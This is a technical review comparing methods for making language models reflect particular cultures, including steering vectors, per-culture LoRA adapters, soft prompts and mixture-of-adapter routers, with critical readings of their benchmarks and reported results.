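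The judges' idea of faithfulness is also questionable. Naming Egypt in the kite prompt produced a story about a boy called Youssef under a desert sky, which scored 5 out of 10 for faithfulness. Adding steering produced a story about a boy called Ka-Ra, whose kite carries hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus. That story scored 6, although an Egyptian child today is far more likely to be called Youssef. For India, naming the country produced a review of a tea-brewing gadget, and steering produced a review of a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with an aroma of turmeric. Both scored 7 for faithfulness, but the cooker scored 6 for rarity and the tea-maker 2. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too hard could produce caricatures.

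### The choice of strength and the measure of bias

For each country, Khanuja and colleagues tried steering strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. They chose the lowest one at which the steered texts beat the prompted texts on cultural score and scored at least 5 out of 10 for fluency, then compared steering with prompting head to head. They describe no separate prompts for choosing the strength, so they probably ran the comparisons on the same prompts where steering had already scored higher. This would inflate the win rates, though perhaps not by much. They tried only four strengths, chose the lowest that passed instead of the best, and still found that steering lost to prompting for Egypt and Israel.

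The prompt received no such tuning. "I am from Thailand" contains no request for Thai content, and a request for little-known Thai customs might have done much better on rarity.

The claim that steering reduces the model's Anglophone default has a more serious problem. To measure the default, Khanuja and colleagues convert each generated text into feature activations and find the country prototype it most resembles. Without steering or a country named in the prompt, 33.1% of texts were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. They use an index to measure how unevenly the texts are spread across the 22 countries, where zero means equal shares. The index was 0.333 without either intervention, 0.115 when the prompts named countries, and 0.051 with steering.

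But the steering vectors come from the same prototypes. A vector that strengthens Thailand's features should make a text score as Thai on a measure that counts those features, whether or not a Thai reader would agree. The index also pools the texts for all 22 target countries. If steering works at all, it will spread these texts across the countries, so a low index isn't evidence that the model has lost its default. Even in the most balanced condition, with an index of 0.045, 13.1% of texts were closest to the United States, almost three times an equal share. The judges' comparisons are better evidence for CuE because they don't depend on its features.

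### Training a sparse vector instead of averaging one

*YaPO* (short for "Yet another Policy Optimization") uses SAE features too, but trains the vector. It changes an activation h in this way:

h′ = Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + λv)) + (h − Dec(Enc(h)))

Enc converts the activation into feature amounts, and λv raises or lowers them. ReLU sets any negative amount to zero, and Dec converts the result back into an activation. The last bracket adds back what the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so setting v to zero leaves the model unchanged.

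Each training example has a question, a preferred answer y⁺ (the Egyptian one, say) and a rejected answer y⁻. Let Δ(y) be the log-probability of an answer with steering minus its log-probability without. Training adjusts v to reduce

loss = −log σ( dβ [Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The sign d is +1 or −1 at random. When it is −1, training subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite preference, so the same vector has to work in both directions. The language model and the autoencoder stay frozen.

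At the start, both Δ terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and adding the vector raises the log-probability of the Egyptian answer by 0.8 and lowers that of the other answer by 0.4. The bracket is then 1.2 and the loss falls to 0.26.

*YaPO* reports that its loss dropped below 0.1 in under 150 steps. The loss for BiPO, an earlier method that trains a vector directly in the residual stream with the same kind of objective, was still above 0.3 after 600 steps. The paper attributes the faster drop to cleaner features. But for Gemma 2 2B, YaPO's vector has about 65,000 trainable parameters and BiPO's has 2,304, which may explain part of the difference. YaPO's objective has no penalty for non-zero entries, so it doesn't require the trained vector to be sparse.

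The benchmark covers fifteen cultural contexts in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, with 45,354 items on 52 topics such as desserts, commuting and mourning. It compares countries that share a language, for example Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal. Every question has one version that names the country and one that doesn't. People wrote the initial questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers in the role of an expert from each country, so a "correct" Moroccan answer is one that Gemini generated as Moroccan.

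The comparison includes four kinds of steering vector. Each is either averaged or trained, and either dense (built in the residual stream) or sparse (built from SAE features). The table shows results for a mix of questions, some that name the country and some that don't. The figures for Gemma 2 2B are averages over the five languages, and the Gemma 2 9B tests covered only Arabic. A language model scored the written answers out of 10.

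| Vector | 2B, multiple choice | 2B, written | 9B Arabic, multiple choice | 9B Arabic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.97 | 24.1% | 5.22 |
| Averaged, dense (CAA) | 39.1% | 2.64 | 24.9% | 3.76 |
| Averaged, sparse (SAS) | 37.7% | 5.01 | 25.4% | 5.94 |
| Trained, dense (BiPO) | 30.4% | 5.24 | 26.5% | 5.60 |
| Trained, sparse (YaPO) | 42.6% | 5.27 | 25.6% | 5.67 |

YaPO's clearest lead was on multiple choice with the smaller model, where the plain averaged vector still came within four points. In written answers, the averaged dense vector almost halved the score. Either using sparse features or training the vector avoided that drop, and doing both added little. BiPO wrote better answers than YaPO in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO did better in Arabic and Hindi. In English, YaPO's written answers scored slightly below those of the unsteered model (6.39 against 6.55).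 With the 9B model, BiPO led on multiple choice and SAS on written answers, although the researchers had tuned the strength of only the averaged vectors for that model.

Training makes the steering strength, λ, easier to set. Accuracy with the averaged vectors often collapsed once λ rose above about 0.5, whereas YaPO still worked well at 1.5 or 2.

Unlike Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors, YaPO could match the effect of naming the country in the question. On English multiple-choice questions with no country named, it scored 44.1%, compared with 43.4% for the unsteered model with the country named. In Hindi, the scores were 54.1% and 32.7%. This is weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because Gemini wrote the vector's training answers in the same way as the test answers. Gemini also wrote each country's option in the local dialect, so a vector could raise the score by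 making the model favour Egyptian Arabic without making it favour Egyptian customs.

In its results, *YaPO* mostly raised accuracy on both explicit and implicit questions. It did not consistently close the gap between them, although the paper's introduction says it does. On multiple-choice questions with the 2B model, the gap shrank from 14 to 12 points in English but grew from 11 to 14.5 in Spanish.

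Countries that share a language remained hard to tell apart. On the mixed Arabic questions, YaPO brought the 2B model to 50.2% for Egypt but only 13.6% for Morocco, and the 9B model scored 8.3% for Morocco. Both Morocco scores are below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. The autoencoder may be part of the problem, because neither CuE nor YaPO can steer along a feature that it never learned. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent rarer, language-specific features weakly or not at all.

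### CultureSteer

CultureSteer, which Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, introduced, learns a matrix for each culture instead of a vector. It changes the model's final representation h before the model predicts the next word:

h′ = h + εhW(c)

W(c) is the matrix for culture c, and ε is a small constant. The added vector depends on h, so the same matrix can shift "red" and "wedding" in different directions.

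The training data are word associations from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China. For "red", British people tend to think of anger and Australians of bureaucracy. Dai and colleagues trained the matrices together with a LoRA adapter and tested them on held-out words. Their score measures how many of people's associations appear among the model's top predictions, with more weight on the most common ones. For the top ten predictions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.5 across the four cultures with CultureSteer, 37.3 with a prompt naming the culture and 24.0 with neither. Liu, Shrestha and Huang (2026), in *ALIGN*, have since trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a few million associations, and these models matched or beat untuned 70-billion-parameter models.

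Most of CultureSteer's gain, however, comes from its shared LoRA training rather than from switching cultures. On American associations, Llama's score rose from 29.3 to 64.4 when Dai and colleagues trained it without any culture matrix, and to 67.6 with the American one. With the British matrix it scored 64.5, about the same as with none. The matrix made a larger difference for Chinese associations in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the score rose from 17.2 to 33.5 without it and to 44.9 with it, but the shared training still accounted for more than half of the improvement.

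## The case for a separate adapter for each culture

Most of CultureSteer's improvement came from training weights rather than from switching between cultures, as supporters of adapters would expect. Steering can only bring out what a model has already learned, and for many places that may be too little. In *The Culture Within*, models followed local norms much more often when the prompt stated the norm than when it only named the country. Training can add the missing information to the model so that users don't have to include it in every prompt.

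In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) argue that prompting assumes the model knows enough about every culture, and that it works worst for cultures with little text in the training data. Pre-training a new model on local text is too expensive for most researchers, and there may not be enough of that text. Training can also change a wrong default. A model may know what most Jordanians think about religion and still give a Finnish answer unless someone mentions Jordan.

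Adapters make it practical to keep separate weights for each culture. A rank-64 adapter on two of the attention matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 27 million parameters, a third of 1% of the model. Ten such adapters add 273 million parameters to one shared base, whereas ten fully fine-tuned copies would have 80 billion in total. The base stays frozen, so training the Turkish adapter cannot damage the Korean one.

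Separate adapters also keep a correction for one group from harming another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked Bielik 11B, a Polish model, to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10 while playing people of various ages and education levels from the United States, Slovakia and China. They compared its answers with the WVS and found that the five groups it represented worst were all American. They then trained a LoRA adapter on those groups' answers to other WVS questions, using fewer than 1,200 training pairs and 15 minutes on one GPU. The adapter reduced the error for the five groups by 16.8% on the question about God, which was not in the training data. But after training, the five worst-represented groups were all elderly Chinese people. An engineer who loaded this adapter only for Americans would keep the improvement and leave Chinese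 users with the original model, provided the system could identify the American users.

### Fine-tuning on fifty survey questions

Much of this work started with CultureLLM. Li and colleagues chose 50 WVS questions and treated each culture's average answer as correct, using Jordan and Iraq for Arabic culture and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. GPT-4 reworded each question and suggested synonyms, and a filter removed versions that differed too much from the original. This produced 500 more examples, all with the original answers. The filter missed at least one bad version, in which making one's parents proud became a hope "to bring vanity to my parents".

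Researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 into nine culture-specific models and one shared model for all nine cultures, at about $6 per model. They tested the models on 59 datasets, which mostly involved classifying online posts as offensive, hateful or spam. On average, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1%, and the shared model beat it by a little over 4%.

It is hard to see how 50 opinions about family, religion and politics could teach a model what counts as an insult in Bengali. Li and colleagues base their explanation on a psychological theory that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. Their examples also suggest a simpler explanation, that some of the improvement may come from greater willingness to answer. GPT-3.5 often replied that it couldn't judge a post without more context, while the fine-tuned models answered directly.

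### One LoRA adapter for each culture

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested the approach on open-weight models and varied the training data. They covered ten cultures, again defined mainly by language, and trained each adapter in the same way:

1. Load the base model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and freeze them.
2. Attach rank-64 LoRA matrices to the query and value projections in every layer. These are parts of attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The query helps determine which tokens count, and the value is what they contribute.
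3. Train only the LoRA matrices, for six passes over one culture's data.
4. At test time, load the adapter for the culture that the test belongs to.

In the last step, the researchers choose the adapter by hand (the Korean adapter for a Korean test), so the system doesn't have to detect the culture.

Adilazuarda and colleagues compared three kinds of training text. The World Values Survey (WVS) data consist of survey questions, such as whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, and their answers. The Wikipedia articles describe a culture's history and traditions in general terms. The *NormAd* data contain etiquette stories, each with a rule and an explanation. They expected the articles and stories to help because people often don't behave as their survey answers suggest.

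Their main test was classifying offensive posts, as in CultureLLM. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The model in the first row has no adapter, only a prompt telling it that it is a chatbot from the country and understands that country's culture.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
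|---|---|---|---|
| None (cultural prompt) | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| WVS | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| *NormAd* | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| WVS and *NormAd* | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Stories helped Llama a great deal, especially when combined with survey answers. But no adapter for Gemma or Qwen did better than the prompt, and survey answers alone didn't beat the prompt for any of the three models. Llama was also the weakest of the three before training. With only the prompt, 21% of its responses were invalid, meaning they were nonsensical or didn't answer the question. Survey training cut this to 11% without raising the F1 score, so the model had learned to answer in the right form but was no better at judging the posts.

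Classifying offensive posts is also an indirect test of cultural values, because someone can recognise Turkish insults without sharing Turkish views on religion. An adapter could change a model's views without making it better at recognising insults.

### Whether the adapters stay distinct

If each adapter has learned its own culture, the Korean adapter should do best on the Korean test, the Greek adapter on the Greek test, and so on. Adilazuarda and colleagues turn this into a score called C-DIST. Let M(i, j) be the F1 score of culture i's adapter on culture j's test. With n cultures,

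C-DIST = (1/n) Σⱼ M(j, j) / maxᵢ M(i, j)

Suppose the Turkish adapter scores 30 on the Turkish test, and the Korean adapter has the best score on that test, 40. Turkey then contributes 30/40, or 0.75. The overall score is 1 if every adapter is the best on its own test.

Llama's survey-only adapters had a C-DIST of 0.76. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best on their own tests, and the Spanish one was also the best on seven others, including Arabic and Bengali. (The paper's text instead describes every adapter as doing well on the Spanish test, so the labels on its table of scores may be swapped.) Adding *NormAd* to the survey data raised C-DIST to 0.89 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma, and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen. The paper concludes that survey data alone make cultures more alike and that narratives keep them distinct. The claim about narratives holds for *NormAd*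 combined with the survey, but not for narratives in general, since using all three sources gave the lowest C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen and tied for the lowest for Llama.

A high C-DIST score also doesn't prove that adapters are distinct, because ten identical adapters would tie on every test and score exactly 1. Qwen's high scores could mean that its adapters changed little, which would fit with F1 scores that stayed within five points of the prompt's. Llama's 0.76 does show that its survey-only adapters behave differently from one another, but not in ways that match their cultures.

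Separate adapters don't clearly beat a single adapter trained on everyone's answers, which weakens the case for them. With survey data, the instruction-tuned Llama averaged 34.6 with a single adapter and 28.0 with separate ones on the same set of tests. Li and colleagues had found the reverse with GPT-3.5.

### What happens to factual knowledge

Adilazuarda and colleagues also ran each adapter on MMLU, whose questions about subjects such as biology and mathematics should have the same answers everywhere. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 45.4 without an adapter and 42.8 on average with the survey-only adapters. It gave no invalid answers in either case, so this looks like a small loss of accuracy. The base version of Llama fell from 35.1 to 33.6 on average, but its scores ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Differences between Turkish and Bangladeshi opinions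 about family and religion are unlikely to explain such a gap in scores on academic subjects. The training seems to have disturbed the base model in some way unrelated to the content of those opinions.

After training on *NormAd* alone, Llama scored 19.6 on MMLU and Gemma scored 8.1, largely because 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid. Six passes over stories and explanations had mostly stopped the models from answering multiple-choice questions, which is different from forgetting the facts. Adding the survey data, which are in question-and-answer form, removed the invalid answers and raised the scores to 50.4 for Llama, higher than before any cultural training, and 55.2 for Gemma. The survey data may therefore help mainly by keeping the model answering questions, while the stories supply more of the cultural content.

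### Twenty-two adapted versions of one model

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, offer a more recent test with a larger model and a better human comparison. They collected Re³Culture, a dataset of values and judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. To see whether cultural fine-tuning could stand in for asking people, they trained 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B, one for each available pairing of a country with one of six existing datasets:

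| Dataset | What the model learns to produce | Examples per country |
|---|---|---|
| WVS | The country's most common survey answer | 222–258 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | The most common answer in WVS and Pew surveys | 271–891 |
| CultureLLM | Survey answers to reworded questions | 980–1,000 |
| CulturePark | Answers and reasons from conversations between AI agents playing different cultures | 626–719 |
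| CAReDiO | AI-written answers refined to be representative and distinctive | 936–2,060 |
| CARE (China and Japan only) | AI responses that people rated 8 to 10 | 1,053–1,293 |

Each version is a separate rank-32 LoRA adapter on the same frozen base model. The adapters cover more of the model than those of Adilazuarda and colleagues. They apply to all four attention projections (query, key, value and output) and the three matrices of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention. Training makes three passes over the data and computes the loss only on the answers.

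Yao and colleagues compared these versions with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6, and with regional ones such as Japan's LLM-jp, Korea's EXAONE and Singapore's SEA-LION. They gave every model a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values and measured how far each model's profile of ten values was from the average of the human participants in each country. For comparison, they also measured this distance for random subsets of those participants.

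Asking a model to play a member of the culture brought all three groups closer to the human profile, including the fine-tuned versions, so the prompt still helped when a model had an adapter trained for a country. Even with role-playing, a substantial gap remained between the models and random subsets of real people, and Yao and colleagues report no special advantage for the fine-tuned versions. The simulated people also differed less from one another than real people did, and resembled adults under 45 more than older ones.

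The human data give another reason to doubt survey training. Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, then checked whether each person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher. The answers did so about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An adapter could therefore reproduce a country's survey answers perfectly and still predict poorly what people there would do about an ageing parent or an unfair boss.

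### One answer for a whole country

Yao and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their survey-trained versions. They use each country's most common survey answer as the correct one in the training data, which leaves out disagreement within the country.

The WVS question about God shows how much this can discard. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, 39% of American respondents chose 10, the highest importance, and the average answer was 6.7. If 10 is the most common answer, the training label is 10, although 61% of Americans chose something else. Let p(k) be the share of training examples with answer k, and q(k) the probability that the model gives it. Training reduces

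loss = −Σ p(k) log q(k)

which is lowest when q equals p. With one label per question, p is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for all the others, so a perfectly trained adapter would say 10 every time.

Czolgowski and Iyasele use the Wasserstein distance, which penalises this. It is the average number of points on the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, divided here by 9, the largest possible move. For a model that always says 10, the distance from the American answers is (10 − 6.7) / 9, or 0.37. Before fine-tuning, Bielik was almost as far, 0.365, from American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, because it answered 5 about 90% of the time. Training on the most common answer could therefore replace a model that almost always answers 5 with one that always gives the most devout answer, without bringing it closer to Americans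 as a group.

CultureLLM trains on average answers, which avoids the extremes, but in a divided country few people may give the average answer. It would be better to include each answer in the training data as often as people gave it. The same loss would then train the model to match the real spread of opinion. Training on a single answer to each question is one way that cultural fine-tuning can make a model's answers less diverse, but adapters don't require it.

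### Soft prompts as the smallest module

A swappable module can be much smaller than a LoRA adapter. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the word vectors of the user's text. These vectors need not correspond to real words, so a computer can adjust them freely. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues, 2025) uses ten of them per country. For Llama 3.1 8B that is 40,960 numbers, ten times as many as in a single steering vector and less than a six-hundredth as many as in the rank-64 adapter described above.

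Their target is a country's profile on six dimensions defined by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. His survey has 24 scored questions with answers from 1 to 5, and each dimension is a weighted sum of average answers. For individualism,

IDV = 35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C

where m₄ is the average answer to question 4 and C is a constant. The error is the average difference between the model's six scores and the country's published ones.

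Ordinary fine-tuning compares the model's next token with a correct one and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to make the correct token more likely. Here there are no correct tokens, only an error calculated after the model has answered the whole survey. If the model's individualism score is 35 points too low, raising its answer to question 4 by one point would fix it, but so would raising its answer to question 9. A tiny change in the soft prompt usually leaves all the written answers the same, so the error stays the same until an answer changes. With access to the model's probabilities, one could replace each written answer with its expected value and obtain a gradient. Masoud and colleagues instead use Differential Evolution, a search method that needs only the final error.

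The search keeps seven candidate soft prompts, which start from the vectors of words such as "China", "culture" and "collectivistic". For each candidate x, it builds a rival:

v = x + β(x_best − x + b − c)

Here x_best is the candidate with the lowest error so far, b and c are two others picked at random, and β is 0.9. If one of the numbers is 0.002 in x, 0.010 in x_best, 0.004 in b and 0.006 in c, then its value in v is 0.002 + 0.9 × (0.008 − 0.002), or 0.0074. The search then mixes x and v, taking each number from v with a probability of 0.9. The mixture replaces x only if it has a lower error on the survey. After at most 50 rounds, the best candidate becomes the country's soft prompt. A run took an average of about 24 hours on one A100 GPU.

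Masoud and colleagues did this for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 15 of 16 cases, the soft prompts had a lower error on Hofstede's survey than an instruction to answer as a person from the country. For the United States, Llama 3.1 8B's error fell from 21.9 to 2.9. The search had used the same questions to choose the prompts, so these results show only that the search works. The paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B on this survey are also identical for India and China, which have different target scores, so one set may be a copying error.

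The WVS is a fairer test because the search never used it. On the WVS, the soft prompts beat the simple instruction in 13 of 16 cases. But a prompt with two example sentences about the country, such as one saying that family is highly valued in Saudi Arabia, had a lower error than the soft prompt in 9 of 16. The examples did better in seven of the eight comparisons on the Llama models, while the soft prompts did better in six of the eight on Mistral 7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For Saudi Arabia, the examples did better with every model. Two sentences take almost no effort to write, so a day of computing per country is hard to justify on these results unless examples work poorly with the model.

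Optimizing too hard for a survey score can also make a model's written answers worse. Masoud and colleagues tried 15 search settings for China. The one with the lowest error on Hofstede's survey scored 10 out of 100 with AI judges that compared its written answers with the unmodified model's, while the other 14 scored between 62 and 80. The researchers warn that national averages can turn into stereotypes, as happened in one of their own samples. When asked "Who are you?", a model with the Saudi soft prompt answered that it was a devout Muslim, born in Mecca and descended from the Prophet Muhammad.

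## Choosing and mixing cultural adapters automatically

Adilazuarda and colleagues picked each adapter by hand, but a chatbot with users all over the world needs to choose automatically. Keeping adapters separate also means that one trained only on Syrian data, for example, gains nothing from Jordanian data. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), training on examples from a single Arab country improved models' results for other Arab countries by 2% to 5% on average.

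A single adapter for everyone would avoid both problems, but its training examples would sometimes contradict one another. Several research groups have therefore tried a compromise that uses a set of adapters and a router to select which ones to apply to each input.

### Mean collapse

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a survey question on a ten-point scale, with one group's answers centred on 2 and the other's on 9. A model trained to minimise squared error has to predict every answer with a single number, m. The first group's examples pull m down in proportion to m − 2, and the second group's pull it up in proportion to 9 − m. The two pulls cancel at 5.5, so m stops changing there, although hardly anyone in either group would give that answer.

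Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, call this mean collapse. They prove it for a model that has to fit one normal curve to a mixture of groups. If the groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the data, the best-fitting curve has its centre at

μ* = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

With equal groups, the average is 5.5. If the first group is four times as large as the second, the average is 3.4, so it leans towards the group that supplied more data. The curve also becomes too wide. If the groups are equal in size and each has a variance of 1, the fitted variance is 1 + 3.5² = 13.25, which makes almost every answer on the scale look plausible. Among the real answers, 5.5 would be only about 1/230 as common as 2. A model that receives the group as an input can fit a separate curve to each group, each with a variance of 1.

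The proof depends on restricting the model to a single curve, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A language model assigns a separate probability to each of the ten answers, so it could give 2 and 9 a probability of one half each. If the prompt states the user's group, one set of weights could also learn to answer 2 for one group and 9 for the other. Only experiments can show whether conflicting examples prevent a real model from learning this.

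Real groups also overlap much more than these two. Americans, for example, disagree widely about the importance of God. Differences between countries are clearer across many questions at once. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from, using all of their survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

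### CuMA: a router that reads a profile

Sun and colleagues' system, CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters), adds eight LoRA adapters, called experts, to one frozen model. It works in five steps:

1. Turn the user's profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand".
2. Pass the sentence through a frozen embedding model, which returns a vector of 1,024 numbers. People with similar profiles get similar vectors.
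3. At each adapted layer, join this vector to the vector h of the current token. A small network, the router, uses the combined vector to give each expert a score.
4. Keep the two highest scores and convert them into weights g that add up to 1. The other six experts get a weight of 0.
5. Add the weighted contributions of the two chosen experts to the frozen layer's output:

h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

If experts 3 and 7 have the highest scores, 2.0 and 1.0, then g₃ is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73, and g₇ is about 0.27. Training on this example changes only those two experts and the router, so a Thai Buddhist's answers about religion cannot change an expert used only for other people's examples. The router's input also includes the question, so the same person may get different experts for a question about religion and one about taxes.

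Training reduces

loss = −log P(y | x, d) + 0.01 × 8 Σ fᵢPᵢ

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct answer y, given the question x and the profile d. In the second term, fᵢ is expert i's share of the selections and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. The value of 8 Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 when the router uses all eight experts equally, and 4 when it uses only two equally. Without this penalty, a router can keep selecting the same few experts and leave the rest untrained.

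For conversations, a further training stage uses preferences. One version, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes an answer the user chose more likely relative to one the user rejected. The other, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples eight answers, scores them, and reinforces those above the group's average.

Sun and colleagues tested CuMA on three datasets. In WorldValuesBench, a model predicts a person's WVS answer from a profile, and they used 500,000 examples from 65 countries. Community Alignment and PRISM contain people's preferences between chatbot responses. The baselines included prompts, adapters and full fine-tuning on everyone's data, and HydraLoRA, an earlier mixture whose router uses only the text as input. The table shows WorldValuesBench results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers, where lower is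 better.

| Method | Parameters trained | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0% | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Prompt with the profile | 0% | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| One shared LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 49.0% | 0.198 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.6% | 0.188 |

CuMA's 5-point lead over full fine-tuning is good evidence that the routing helps, because full fine-tuning could change every weight in the model. The 10-point lead over the shared adapter is less convincing, because with Llama 3.1 8B that adapter picked the right answer less often (34.3%) than the untrained model did with the profile in its prompt (37.1%). Training on so many survey answers should not make a model worse at choosing them, so the shared adapter was probably poorly tuned.

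In open conversation, GPT-4o preferred CuMA's answers to the base model's 78.2% of the time on Community Alignment, compared with 73.6% for HydraLoRA and 68.5% for full fine-tuning. GPT-4o had also supplied the scores for these models' GRPO training, so they were optimised for the preferences of the model that judged them. CuMA did almost as well with DPO (77.5%), which didn't use those scores. Human auditors judged 100 samples against cultural profiles from the WVS and put CuMA's win rate at 74%.

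### What the routing contributes

Removing the profile vector from the router lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 47.1%. That is still above full fine-tuning, perhaps because the prompt also stated the profile and the router could use that instead. Having the profile in the prompt mattered more than giving the router the vector, since keeping the vector but replacing the prompt with a generic instruction lowered accuracy to 44.3%.

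Sun and colleagues also tested a version in which all eight experts act on every input, in varying proportions. Accuracy fell to 48.1%. They describe this version as effectively a dense model, in which every example changes the same weights, and take the drop as evidence that experts must stay separate. But it still scored higher than full fine-tuning, so strict separation accounts for only part of CuMA's advantage, about 2.6 points.

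Another reported sign of mean collapse is that dense models spread their probability more evenly over the answers than CuMA does, with an entropy (a measure of this spread) of about 1.38 compared with 1.17. But we would expect lower entropy from any model that had learned more from the profiles, with or without interference. CuMA's lower Wasserstein distance is better evidence, because it compares the model's spread of answers with that of real people.

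CuMA has eight experts for 65 countries, so countries have to share experts. To see what the experts correspond to, Sun and colleagues averaged the routing weights for each country and plotted the results in two dimensions. Countries formed groups resembling those on the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as an African-Islamic group and a Confucian one. CuMA can therefore share training between related cultures, which separate adapters cannot do. But much of this grouping may come from the frozen embedding model, which already places profiles with a similar religion or geography close together before the router learns anything about values.

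The routing also depends on the kind of question. When people from different groups asked the same maths problem, the experts the router chose for them overlapped by 76.4%, compared with 18.2% for survey questions. Choosing two of eight experts at random would give an overlap of 18% to 25%, depending on how one counts it, so the maths figure is more informative. The router seems to have learned to treat maths problems similarly whoever asks them.

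CuMA also did well on profiles left out of training, with 48.1% accuracy. These were new combinations of attributes such as age, gender and education, from countries already in the training data. A model trained on many Thai Buddhists in their fifties may be able to handle another one but not someone from a country missing from the data.

All this makes the model slower. The first word of an answer took 125 milliseconds with the rank-8 version, compared with 46 for a single LoRA adapter. Engineers can't fold the experts into the base weights, as they can with an ordinary adapter, because the mixture changes from token to token.

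### CultureManager: choosing from the text

CuMA needs a profile, whereas CultureManager, from *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), infers the culture from the input. CultureManager also addresses the mismatch between training on surveys and practical tasks. For example, training a model on survey answers about the importance of family in Turkey doesn't teach it that the "OK" hand sign is offensive there.

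CultureManager starts with the names of the cultures and tasks and a few unlabelled examples of each task. GPT-4o writes search queries, some about the task and some about the culture in general. A search agent summarises the web pages it finds, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task. For gender bias detection in Chinese, one query about traditional values and perceptions of gender led to a short text about rural parents who put their sons' education before their daughters'. No person checked the individual examples. Each culture gets about 1,000 examples and its own LoRA adapter.

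The base model itself acts as the router. For each new input, the system prompts it to select the most relevant culture from a list that includes "Others". The system then loads the adapter for that culture, or no adapter if the model selects "Others".

Zhang and colleagues compared this with adapters trained on survey answers, either one per culture or one for all five. They used both the original WVS questions and CultureLLM's reworded ones. The table shows average F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks per culture, such as detecting spam, threats or hate speech.

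| Culture | WVS, separate | WVS, pooled | Reworded, separate | Reworded, pooled | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

CultureManager had the best average for every culture in this table, probably in large part because it was trained in the format of the test and the survey adapters were not. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it barely beat a cultural prompt on the Arabic tasks (67.6 against 67.2), but it raised the Bengali average to 50.7, from 33.0 without adaptation.

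### How much cultures interfere

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pooling causes interference between cultures, but their survey results are close to even. Pooling usually hurt with the original WVS questions, but it helped three of the five cultures with the reworded ones. When a further test of cultural knowledge with Qwen2.5 7B is included, separate training did better in 11 of 20 comparisons and pooled training in 9. Pooling CultureManager's own data hurt performance more, which they attribute to the variety of task formats, since each culture had its own tasks. That result therefore mixes conflicts between cultures with conflicts between tasks, such as spam detection and stereotype detection.

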